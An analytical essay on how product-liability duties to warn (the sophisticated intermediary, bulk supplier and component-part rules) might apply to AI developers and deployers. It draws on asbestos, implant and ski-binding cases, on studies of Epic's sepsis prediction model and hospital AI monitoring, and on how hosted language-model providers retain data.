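Whether a supplier can feasibly warn the final user depends largely on how it delivers the product. A supplier of packaged goods can print a warning on the package, but one that delivers a chemical by tank truck has no package for the final user to see and probably does not know who that user is. This difficulty counts in the supplier's favour but does not decide the case.

Special Electric's evidence was weak on every point. Johns-Manville required warning labels on bags of asbestos, but the Long Beach plant's general supervisor recalled that the crocidolite bags had none until the early 1980s. Johns-Manville knew about the dangers of asbestos in general, but nobody proved that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was. At least one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds. The trial record did not show that Special Electric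 had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

The court decided only that the evidence did not oblige a jury to find Special Electric's reliance on Johns-Manville reasonable, a defence Special Electric had never put to the jury. It did not rule out that such reliance could have been reasonable. But the testimony about Johns-Manville's own workers is a good reason to ask separately whether a buyer understands a danger and whether it will be candid about it. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous long before it told the people who handled it.

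### What the buyer "should" know

Appellate Strategist's *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (2016) reports that all seven justices adopted the rule and agreed that Special Electric had lost, but split five to two over how to apply the rule. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, objected to letting a supplier skip the warning just because the buyer should have known of the danger. In their view, the supplier must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is actually aware of the danger.

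The majority had relied on the California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), in which a highly certified air-conditioning technician sued an equipment manufacturer over a gas that forms when heat reaches leftover refrigerant. The court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained professionals of dangers generally known in their trade. Cantil-Sakauye thought this made sense for a large class of technicians whom the manufacturer never meets and cannot test individually, but that a supplier selling to one company can warn it directly, in the offer, in the contract or on the packaging. She also pointed out that if every firm in a chain reasoned as the majority allowed, each would assume that the next one already knew, and nobody would warn anyone.

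The facts supported her. Johns-Manville's mine produced chrysotile, a less dangerous form of asbestos, and an expert testified that mesothelioma caused only about 0.4% of deaths among Quebec's asbestos miners and millers. Witnesses estimated that crocidolite was from five to several hundred times as toxic as chrysotile. A supplier could infer from the mine and the laboratories that Johns-Manville must know everything about asbestos, and be badly wrong about the kind the supplier was selling.

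The majority said that a seller need not tell a buyer what the buyer already knows, which is fair when the buyer does know. The two standards differ most when the buyer does not know, and in those cases a sentence in the contract would have done some good and taken almost no effort to add.

A Minnesota case shows how specific the buyer's knowledge may have to be. Lawrence Gray worked in a foundry for more than 40 years and developed silicosis, a lung disease, from silica dust. The foundry knew that silica was dangerous. It monitored the air, handed out respirators and had required yearly chest X-rays since the 1950s. But there was evidence that its sand supplier, Badger Mining, knew more than the foundry did, namely that disposable masks do not seal well enough to keep out the very fine dust that foundry work creates. Badger had stopped its own employees from using them, but its safety sheet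 told customers to use government-approved respirators, a category that included disposable ones.

Justice Hanson (2004) wrote in *Gray v. Badger Mining Corp* that some courts excuse the supplier if the employer's knowledge of the dangers is "equal to that of the supplier", or if the supplier makes it equal through adequate warnings and instructions. The Minnesota Supreme Court would not excuse Badger, the supplier, as a matter of law, because the evidence left both points in dispute. A year earlier, in *Conwed Corp. v. Union Carbide Corp* (2003), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had rejected an asbestos supplier's argument that it did not matter whether a supplier knew more than its buyer.

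### A ski shop that knew what to do

Suppliers sometimes win. In January 1981 Cathy Persons rented skis with Salomon bindings from a shop called Cornice and wore them with her own boots. The boots were made of a thermoplastic that creates too much friction for the binding to release safely unless someone lubricates it first, and nobody had. She fell in deep snow, the binding did not release, and she injured her knee.

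In *Persons v. Salomon North America, Inc* (1990), Salomon knew about the problem with the boots and had not warned the plaintiff, but it had used technical manuals and certification courses to teach rental shops to recognise and treat such boots. The jury found for Salomon, and Justice Scotland upheld the verdict.

Persons argued that Salomon could have put a warning decal on the binding, but her own expert admitted that he would have trouble picking out thermoplastic boots in a shop. The reliable test needed a special measuring device, and explaining how to identify the boots took pages of the trial transcript. Scotland compared the skier to a passenger in a small plane, who can't make use of a notice of the plane's weight limit and has to depend on the pilot. But the shop's technician had the boot in front of him and could treat it or refuse to rent out the skis. The shop was also liable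 if it failed to warn its customers. Scotland left open what Salomon would owe someone who bought the bindings directly.

Salomon had given Cornice the means to find and fix the fault, whereas Special Electric could not show that it had consistently passed on a general warning. The buyers' motives probably differed too. Lubricating a boot would have cost Cornice very little, but a cancer warning on every pipe could have driven Johns-Manville's customers to other materials.

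### Ingredients that are safe until someone uses them badly

Suppliers of parts have a further defence that can remove the duty to warn altogether. Under the component parts rule, the supplier of a sound part is not liable for a defective finished product unless it was substantially involved in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration caused the defect. The bulk supplier rule applies the same idea to raw materials.

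In *Artiglio*, General Electric sold silicone in 55-gallon drums to a manufacturer of breast implants. One drum of one ingredient and a five-gallon pail of another made enough gel for 880 implants. Women who had received the implants said that General Electric knew or should have known that silicone was unsuitable for medical devices, and had failed to tell its customers.

Justice Benke (1998), in *Artiglio v. General Electric Co*, held that a supplier owes no duty to the final consumer when four conditions hold:

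- The material is not inherently dangerous.
- The supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer.
- The buyer changes it substantially during manufacture.
- The supplier has only a limited role in designing the finished product.

General Electric met all four. Other manufacturers used its silicone safely in many products, and its shipping documents told each buyer to run its own tests. It knew this buyer was making implants, but Benke held that knowing how a customer will use a material does not create a duty to investigate the finished product. Otherwise, a supplier would need an expert in every customer's line of business.

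She distinguished an earlier case about plastic tubing that a surgeon had stretched and soaked to make a heart catheter. The catheter kinked inside the patient, and the court let a jury decide whether the tubing's manufacturer should have warned of this. The surgeon had changed the tubing much less than the implant manufacturer changed the silicone, and he was much less able to test it.

The defence does not cover materials that are dangerous in themselves, such as asbestos, as the Supreme Court of California confirmed in Webb's case. A month later, in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016), the same court held unanimously that the defence also does not apply when a material injures someone who is using it as the supplier intended. Flavio Ramos, a foundry worker, had blamed his lung disease on metal fumes and dust from the materials used to make moulds. The suppliers could not blame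 the design of a finished product, because no finished product had hurt him.

An AI developer would like a court to treat its model like General Electric's silicone, a versatile material that is harmless in most products and risky only because a customer chose to use it in medicine. The comparison works if a clinic feeds the model notes full of abbreviations that only its staff understand, because the clinic has created the problem and is best placed to test for it. The comparison works badly if the model invents facts about drugs for any customer who asks, because that fault was in the model before the clinic bought it.

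The defence also depends on the developer's role in the customer's design. General Electric regularly discussed specifications and problems with the implant manufacturers, but it escaped liability because it had no control over how they designed, tested or labelled the implants. By analogy, a developer should keep this defence if it provides ordinary technical support, but might lose it by helping to design the customer's product. In a lawsuit over a companion chatbot, a bereaved mother alleged that Google had given such help.

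### Dangerous parts that someone else adds

The reverse problem arises when a company sells a harmless product that does not work until the customer adds a dangerous part. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the products were pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended, but the manufacturers delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans who had worked on the ships, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer and died. Their families believed they could not sue the Navy, and the asbestos companies had gone bankrupt, so the families sued the equipment manufacturers.

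Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six of the nine justices, held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when its product requires an added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. A product also "requires" a part if it would be useless without it, or if the manufacturer tells the customer to add it. A manufacturer does not have to warn merely because it could foresee that somebody might combine the two, because it would then have to imagine and warn about countless combinations.

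The ruling covers only maritime law, which gives special protection to sailors, and the court expressly declined to set the rule for other cases.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, would have left the duty to warn with whoever made the asbestos. He wrote that someone who buys a butcher's knife expects warnings about knives but not about undercooked meat. He argued that if every manufacturer warned about other companies' products, users would face long and possibly conflicting lists of warnings and stop reading them. He also asked whether a manufacturer may assume that the supplier of the dangerous part will meet its own duty to warn users, which again raises the question of reasonable reliance. And he thought it unfair to hold companies liable for breaking a rule that did not exist when they sold the equipment.

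Both sides cited Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents*, the source of the idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Kavanaugh thought the equipment manufacturer was often better placed to warn, because it knows what the finished combination will be. Gorsuch thought the company that makes the dangerous part understands it best, and that sharing the duty would weaken that company's reason to warn. So the idea does not settle who should warn when one firm understands the part and another understands how people will use it.

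The triage assistant would raise the same problem if the software firm sold it without a language model and each hospital had to connect one rented from another company. The assistant would be useless without a model, so on Kavanaugh's reasoning the software firm should warn hospitals of the dangers it knows of in using a model to rank patients. His view seems better here because the company that rents out the model may not know that anyone is using it for triage.

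### A bank and a three-person start-up

Courts have not settled how the sophisticated intermediary rule would apply to AI models. Suppose a developer's tests show that its language model loses track of figures in long conversations and then confidently states the wrong repayment amount for a loan. The flaw affects two of its customers, a large bank that uses the model to answer borrowers' questions and a three-person start-up that has built it into an app for people behind on their debts. Product liability law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so a borrower who only lost money would probably need a different kind of claim, but the rule's factors are still a sensible guide to who should warn her.

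**Was the buyer warned, or did it already know?** The bank probably employs people who test models, and they certainly know that language models make mistakes. But this knowledge is general, like Johns-Manville's knowledge of asbestos, and doesn't include this particular fault. The developer can inform both customers with the same email. A general caution that "outputs may contain errors" would be too vague, particularly if the developer had told its own staff not to use the model for such calculations. The developer would then be in much the same position as Badger Mining with its masks.

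**Did the developer actually rely on the buyer?** The bank has probably negotiated a contract, which could say who will warn borrowers and how. The start-up may have signed up online and accepted standard terms. A clause in those terms that makes customers responsible for warning their users is some evidence of reliance. But the developer may not know that the app exists, in which case it would struggle to prove that it relied on the start-up.

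**How grave is the risk?** A borrower who trusts a wrong figure could miss a payment and eventually lose her home. The bank's assistant would expose more people to the error, but the start-up's users are already in debt, so a single mistake could hurt them more. Both risks are serious enough that the developer should do more than send a warning.

**Will the buyer pass the warning on?** The bank has lawyers, a compliance department and a reputation to protect, so it can warn borrowers, but it may be less willing to. A notice that the assistant gets sums wrong would send people back to the call centre, where the bank pays staff to answer them. The start-up has an even stronger motive to stay silent because the app is its whole business, and it may not know what the law requires of it. If complaints show the developer that either customer has deleted the warning from its screens, the developer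 can no longer reasonably assume that borrowers will see it.

A developer that can warn users with little effort has a weaker excuse than Special Electric for leaving the warning to others. Special Electric had no way to put a message on Johns-Manville's pipe, but a language model writes the text that the borrower reads. The developer could train it to add, once a conversation gets long, that the borrower should check the figure against her latest statement. She can easily do that, unlike the skier who could not have identified her own boots. The warning might not survive everywhere, since the bank might filter it out and anyone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it.

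Together, the factors suggest that the developer could rely on the bank once they had discussed the fault and agreed how the bank would warn borrowers, as long as the developer saw no sign that the bank was failing to warn them. An email would not be enough for the start-up. The developer should also build the caution into the model's default behaviour and, as Salomon did for rental shops, explain how to test for the fault and avoid it, for example by passing the sums to an ordinary calculator program.

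Developers cannot vet every small customer, and the law demands only reasonable care. But a developer with thousands of unknown customers has no grounds for trusting any of them in particular, so it should put more protection into the model itself. Gorsuch's worry about excessive warnings does apply here. Users would soon ignore a caution on every answer, so the developer should limit it to the long conversations in which the fault appears.

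### Dangers the developer has not found

Suppose instead that the developer never tested long conversations and does not know about the fault. It might still argue that the bank, with all its experts, should have protected its own customers.

The wording of California's rule makes this difficult. To use the defence, a supplier that gave no warning must have known that its buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. A developer that has not identified a danger can't know whether its buyer is or should be aware of it. If no reasonable testing could have revealed the fault, the developer had no duty to warn of it and doesn't need the defence. If reasonable testing would have revealed it, the developer had a duty to warn and seems unable to use the defence.

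Minnesota's formula is less generous to suppliers than its reference to equal knowledge suggests. It should not protect a developer when the developer and the bank both know nothing of the dangers, because Hanson described an employer that already has "a full range of knowledge of the dangers". Protecting the developer in that case would also reward it for not looking for them.

The developer's best reply is that only the bank can find some faults. The bank has the loan records, writes the instructions to the model and sees what borrowers ask. If the model misreads the name of one of the bank's mortgages, the bank should discover that in its tests, just as Benke expected the implant manufacturers to test their implants. The argument does not extend to a fault that affects every customer with long conversations. The developer could find that fault with one set of tests, and it makes little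 sense for each customer to repeat them.

Expertise also goes out of date. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was harmful, but the study that drew attention to mesothelioma in South Africa's crocidolite region appeared only in 1960, and researchers began comparing types of asbestos only in the mid-1960s. A buyer who knew everything there was to know in 1955 could still have needed a warning by 1969, when Webb started handling the pipe. Johns-Manville's scientists occasionally met Special Electric and other suppliers to discuss research, so Special Electric could easily have raised the subject.

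AI models change much faster than the science of asbestos did. If a bank spends three months testing a model and the developer replaces it in the fourth, much of what the bank learned could be obsolete. A developer that wants to rely on the bank's expertise would have to tell the bank what has changed and give it time to test the new version before borrowers start using it.

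## Hospital prediction software: can deployers monitor what they buy?

Hospitals look like expert buyers that a software supplier could safely rely on. They employ doctors and data analysts, and they record what happened to each patient after a program made its prediction. A hospital can also see patterns that a single doctor cannot, as the surgical robot case showed. Most American hospitals now use software that estimates a patient's risk of infection, sudden decline or readmission. Researchers have studied how well some of this software works and how many hospitals check its performance.

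### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are hard to recognise. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model to alert staff to patients who were likely to develop sepsis.

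Epic had trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model used fixed weights to combine items in a patient's record, including antibiotic orders, into a score between 0 and 100. It recalculated the score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold that hospitals could adjust.

Epic told customers that the model achieved between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure of accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

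Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis prediction model, including the University of Michigan's, where Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw the use of machine learning. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, no independent researchers had tested the model, and Singh had become curious about suppliers that disclosed little about how their tools worked. He and his colleagues compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

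The team published its results in June 2021, reporting an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at the hospital's threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they had rechecked patients at every alert to find sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have examined 109 for each case. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

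Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics does not need an alert.

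A later Michigan study of the same model measured the effect of such clues. *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

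Epic disputed the 2021 study's conclusions, saying that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. That is true, but the system already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more. Epic's better argument was that patients had benefited. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson cited other published work in which the odds of dying of sepsis fell by 44%. A mediocre predictor can still help if it makes staff look at patients sooner, but the benefit depends heavily on how each hospital responds to the alerts.

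Singh thought Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, though he did not accuse it of miscalculating. A hospital that read only the information sheet could not have known about this problem.

### The replacement, and who uses it

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it on patients, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

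The new version is better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, depending on the site. They did not measure whether the new version saved lives. All four systems had trained the model on their own data, so the results do not show how it performs at a hospital that has not done so.

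By August 2025, three years after the developer had released a better version, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Switching can take a lot of work, and few hospitals have the staff to test the new version as thoroughly as Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, did. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how its staff matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 visits. They then ran it for more than five months with its scores hidden from clinicians, and checked it against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition Epic had chosen. It fell to 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common early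 step when sepsis is suspected.

### Why a test at one hospital is not enough

The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once. It therefore tended to be less reliable at the hospitals where warnings could help most.

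The right threshold also differs between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases with the new version, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

Hospital routines also affect how useful the model is. The new model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Epic recommends ignoring its early scores for patients without one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition of sepsis within that hour and before a blood count was available, compared with about 10% at Emory. A hospital unaware of this limitation might assume that the model's scores were reliable from the moment patients arrived.

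A model that passes its first test may also get worse as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of the field, cites a Covid-19 diagnostic system whose AUROC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use. Dutta and colleagues looked for such changes and found none, but they had less than six months of data.

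Monitoring becomes harder once staff can see the alerts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient is classed as having a suspected infection partly because a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the patient may count as a case that the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change after the switch. A silent trial avoids this problem by hiding the alerts, but staff have to see them once the system is in use.

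Other Epic models show how little a buyer can infer from the supplier's own figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. Epic's index of patient deterioration scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. Its model for identifying patients near the end of life scored 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic had reported. Some of the studies covered only narrow groups, such as cancer patients, which may explain part of the gap, but a hospital still could not have told from Epic's figures which of the two models to trust.

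### Which hospitals check

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published the first national study of this question in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, using a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients (discussed by Nong in Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias*, 2025).

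Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own tools tested them more often than hospitals that got them from their records supplier. So testing was less common where the hospital was purely a deployer and knew least about how the model was made. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested several reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward, and a belief that nobody requires it.

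Testing has since become more common. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the next year's survey for the federal health department. They found that 82% of hospitals tested models for accuracy, 74% tested for bias and 79% checked models after installation, but these figures include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Fewer had checked all or most of them, especially among small, remote "critical access" hospitals and those outside any hospital group.

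| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Checked all or most after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Very few hospitals said they checked nothing, but 18% did not know whether anyone evaluated their models after installation, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. Hospitals may monitor their models less than the table suggests, because only about half responded and nobody verified their answers. A single test soon after installation could also count as a check.

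The amount of AI that hospitals have to monitor is growing quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Its most common use was to draft notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient, but to check a drafted note, somebody has to know what the doctor and patient said.

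### Who must report a failure

Doctors generally have no federal duty to report a drug's side effects, but hospitals must report some deaths and injuries involving medical devices. Under the FDA's Medical Device Reporting regulation, a hospital has 10 working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. The deadline is the same for a serious injury, but the hospital reports it only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device.

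The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals may report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they don't have to.

These rules are better suited to an infusion pump that stops working than to a prediction model. When a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, nothing visibly breaks, and staff may see only a patient who became ill quickly. Every such model misses some patients even when it works as designed, so one missed case is weak evidence of a fault. The Michigan team found the model's 1,709 missed cases by comparing its scores with thousands of patient records, and no reporting deadline would have required that comparison.

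Many AI tools also fall outside the device rules. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software for administrative tasks such as billing and scheduling. It also excluded some software that advises health professionals, if the software does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can review the reasons for its advice instead of relying mainly on it. Neither the supplier nor the hospital has to file device reports about an excluded tool.

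In 2022 guidance, the FDA said it considers software a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. Revised guidance in January 2026 relaxed the agency's policy on other advisory software, including some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA may never have examined a particular tool, whether or not it considers the tool a device. MedCity News (2021) found several hospitals predicting the diagnosis or course of Covid-19 with algorithms that the FDA had not cleared.

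For AI that does count as a device, manufacturers must investigate complaints, and the FDA can order follow-up studies of certain products. Manufacturers can also seek advance approval for planned updates to a model. But most of what the FDA has published about tracking an AI device's accuracy in use is recommendations and questions. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to plan such monitoring. That September, it asked the public how to measure performance in real hospitals and detect declines. The 2026 review of the field still lists monitoring after release among four critical gaps in American regulation.

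A separate federal rule, issued in 2024, required suppliers of certified health records software to give hospitals information for evaluating its AI tools. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing that requirement. If the department removed it, a hospital would have to negotiate for the information in its contract, which is easier for a large hospital group than for an independent hospital.

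### What suppliers owe after installation

Hospital leaders increasingly say that AI tools are neglected in the years after installation. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a meeting in Los Angeles where technology leaders said that committees now examine most new AI tools before launch, but that hospitals are less clear about who checks a tool 18 months later. Committees may never see features that a supplier switches on inside software the hospital already owns. Only the supplier is certain to know about such a change, so it should at least tell the hospital.

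Responsibility inside hospitals is often unclear. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to the several layers of control that banks use. An account of an industry discussion by the health conference organiser HLTH (2026) instead describes responsibility scattered between departments, with no single team accountable for what happens after a tool goes live. Both descriptions could fit the same hospital, since each person or group may assume that another is checking.

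Cost is another difficulty. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the chief AI officer of Mayo Clinic, one of the best-resourced hospital systems in the country, found the cost of maintaining clinical AI "far higher" than expected. The American Medical Association wants suppliers and hospitals to share the burden, and assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association represents doctors, who have an obvious interest in not carrying all the liability.

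Epic has put more emphasis on giving hospitals ways to adjust and test its models. When Becker's Hospital Review asked about false alarms in 2022, the company said customers could tailor the model to their own practice. In 2024 it published Seismometer, free software for evaluating models on a hospital's own data. Seismometer helps hospitals that have analysts, but an independent rural hospital may have nobody to run it.

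### Faults the hospital can find, and faults it should not have to

The University of Michigan, a deployer, exposed a weakness that was missing from the developer's information sheet. But it had a specialist curious enough to investigate and colleagues who could help him. Other customers had to wait for the journal article, which appeared 20 months after the last patient in the study was admitted.

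Epic chose its own definition of sepsis and could have found the problem with it without Michigan, by testing the model against a stricter definition at the three health systems that supplied its training data. Like the language model's fault in long conversations, this flaw affected every customer, and the developer should have been the one to find it. But only Michigan could establish the best threshold for its patients or the effect of its slower blood counts.

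Some hospitals have too few cases to do even the local part alone. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in more than five months. That might be enough for a rough check of overall accuracy, but not to show whether the model works poorly for a small minority of patients. These hospitals would have to combine their results with others', as the four health systems in the 2026 study did. Each ran the same analysis on its own records and shared only the results, so no patient's data left the site. A developer is well placed to organise this because it already deals with every customer.

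The developer also knows which customers need the most help. Epic was able to tell researchers how many organisations were still using the original sepsis model, so it presumably knows which ones. It could send each of them the independent test results and offer to train the model locally for those without the staff to do it.

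## One model hosted for many firms: what each side can see

A hospital that installs a sepsis model can compare the scores with what happened to its own patients. Monitoring is harder for a firm that rents a language model over the internet, because the model runs on the developer's computers and can change overnight. Those computers process every customer's questions and answers, so the developer could in principle monitor how all its customers use the model. How much it actually sees depends on the contract, and some of the best evidence never passes through the model.

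### Two halves of the evidence

In the earlier example, a bank uses a hosted model to answer borrowers' questions. The developer has its test results and knows when and how it last changed the model. If its contracts allow, it can also compare the bank's traffic with other customers' traffic. The bank wrote the instructions the model receives before each conversation and connected the model to its loan records. It knows who the borrowers are and will find out, perhaps months after a conversation, that one of them missed a payment.

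The developer cannot test the bank's half of the system in advance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what the most advanced models can do depends on the context, the instructions, the tools a customer connects and the software around the model. A test of the bare model therefore covers only part of what the bank runs.

The bank may not have its own half of the records in a usable form either. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business software often records an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents the system looked up or the settings. If a borrower complains in October about an answer from May, the bank can find the answer but may not know which version of the model wrote it.

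Signs of harm can also end up with cloud companies and other firms that build on the model. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single firm can see all of them. They cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Automatic monitors probably catch a smaller share of fluent wrong answers than of crashes or delays, because a fluent wrong answer leaves no sign of a fault in the system.

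### Four ways to supply a model

OpenAI rents its models directly to other firms. Under its current data terms, OpenAI normally keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include customers' prompts, the model's answers and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. That is long enough to investigate a complaint that arrives quickly, but the bank's borrower may not miss her payment until after OpenAI has deleted the conversation.

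Many firms instead rent a model through a cloud company, and which company holds the data can then depend on the service they use. *API and data retention* describes two ways to use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Anthropic handles the data that has to be stored when a firm uses Claude Platform on AWS, but the data stays with Amazon when the firm uses Amazon Bedrock. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS required Bedrock customers to agree that it could keep their data and share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's later terms describe the data as staying in Amazon's environment, so a customer that read the rules in June would need to read them again.

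Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and runs its own classifiers there to detect repeated abuse. As a third firm alongside the developer and the deployer, Microsoft can see suspicious traffic, but it did not train the model, so it may be poorly placed to explain why the model responded as it did.

Some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. OpenAI has to approve each such customer, and the terms make the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. The deployer therefore takes on more of the monitoring under these contracts.

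Under these contracts, the developer's software can still check each exchange as it happens. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, and it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. But the classifiers screen for misuse, so they are unlikely to flag a polite conversation in which the model gives a borrower the wrong figure.

With an open-weight model, the deployer can run everything itself, and the developer learns of a fault only if somebody reports it. The deployer gains control over when the model changes and what is recorded.

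| Arrangement | Who can keep the conversations | Who can compare many deployers | Who can replace a faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Deployer, and developer for a limited time | Developer | Developer |
| Resale through a cloud company | Deployer, and either the cloud company or the developer | Whichever of those two holds the data | Developer, sometimes through the cloud company |
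| Zero data retention | Deployer | Nobody, apart from the developer's automatic safety checks | Developer |
| Open-weight model | Deployer | Nobody | Each deployer for itself |

### What the contracts ask of deployers

Developers' standard terms place broad duties on the firms that rent their models. The services agreement that OpenAI (2025) offered online makes a customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through an application the customer has built. OpenAI's (2026) version for US government buyers has the same clause.

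Anthropic's usage policy works in a similar way. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the version in force since November 12, 2026 applies to firms that rent Claude directly or through a cloud company, and to the people who use those firms' products. The policy has extra rules for high-risk uses. For its workplace product, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* leave the customer to give users any notices the law requires and obtain their consent.

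OpenAI's terms give some business customers a financial reason to keep safeguards on. OpenAI promises to cover these customers against claims that the model's output infringed someone's intellectual property, unless they disabled or ignored the filtering and safety features it provided. A similar promise covering injury claims would give deployers a reason to take more care in preventing injuries too.

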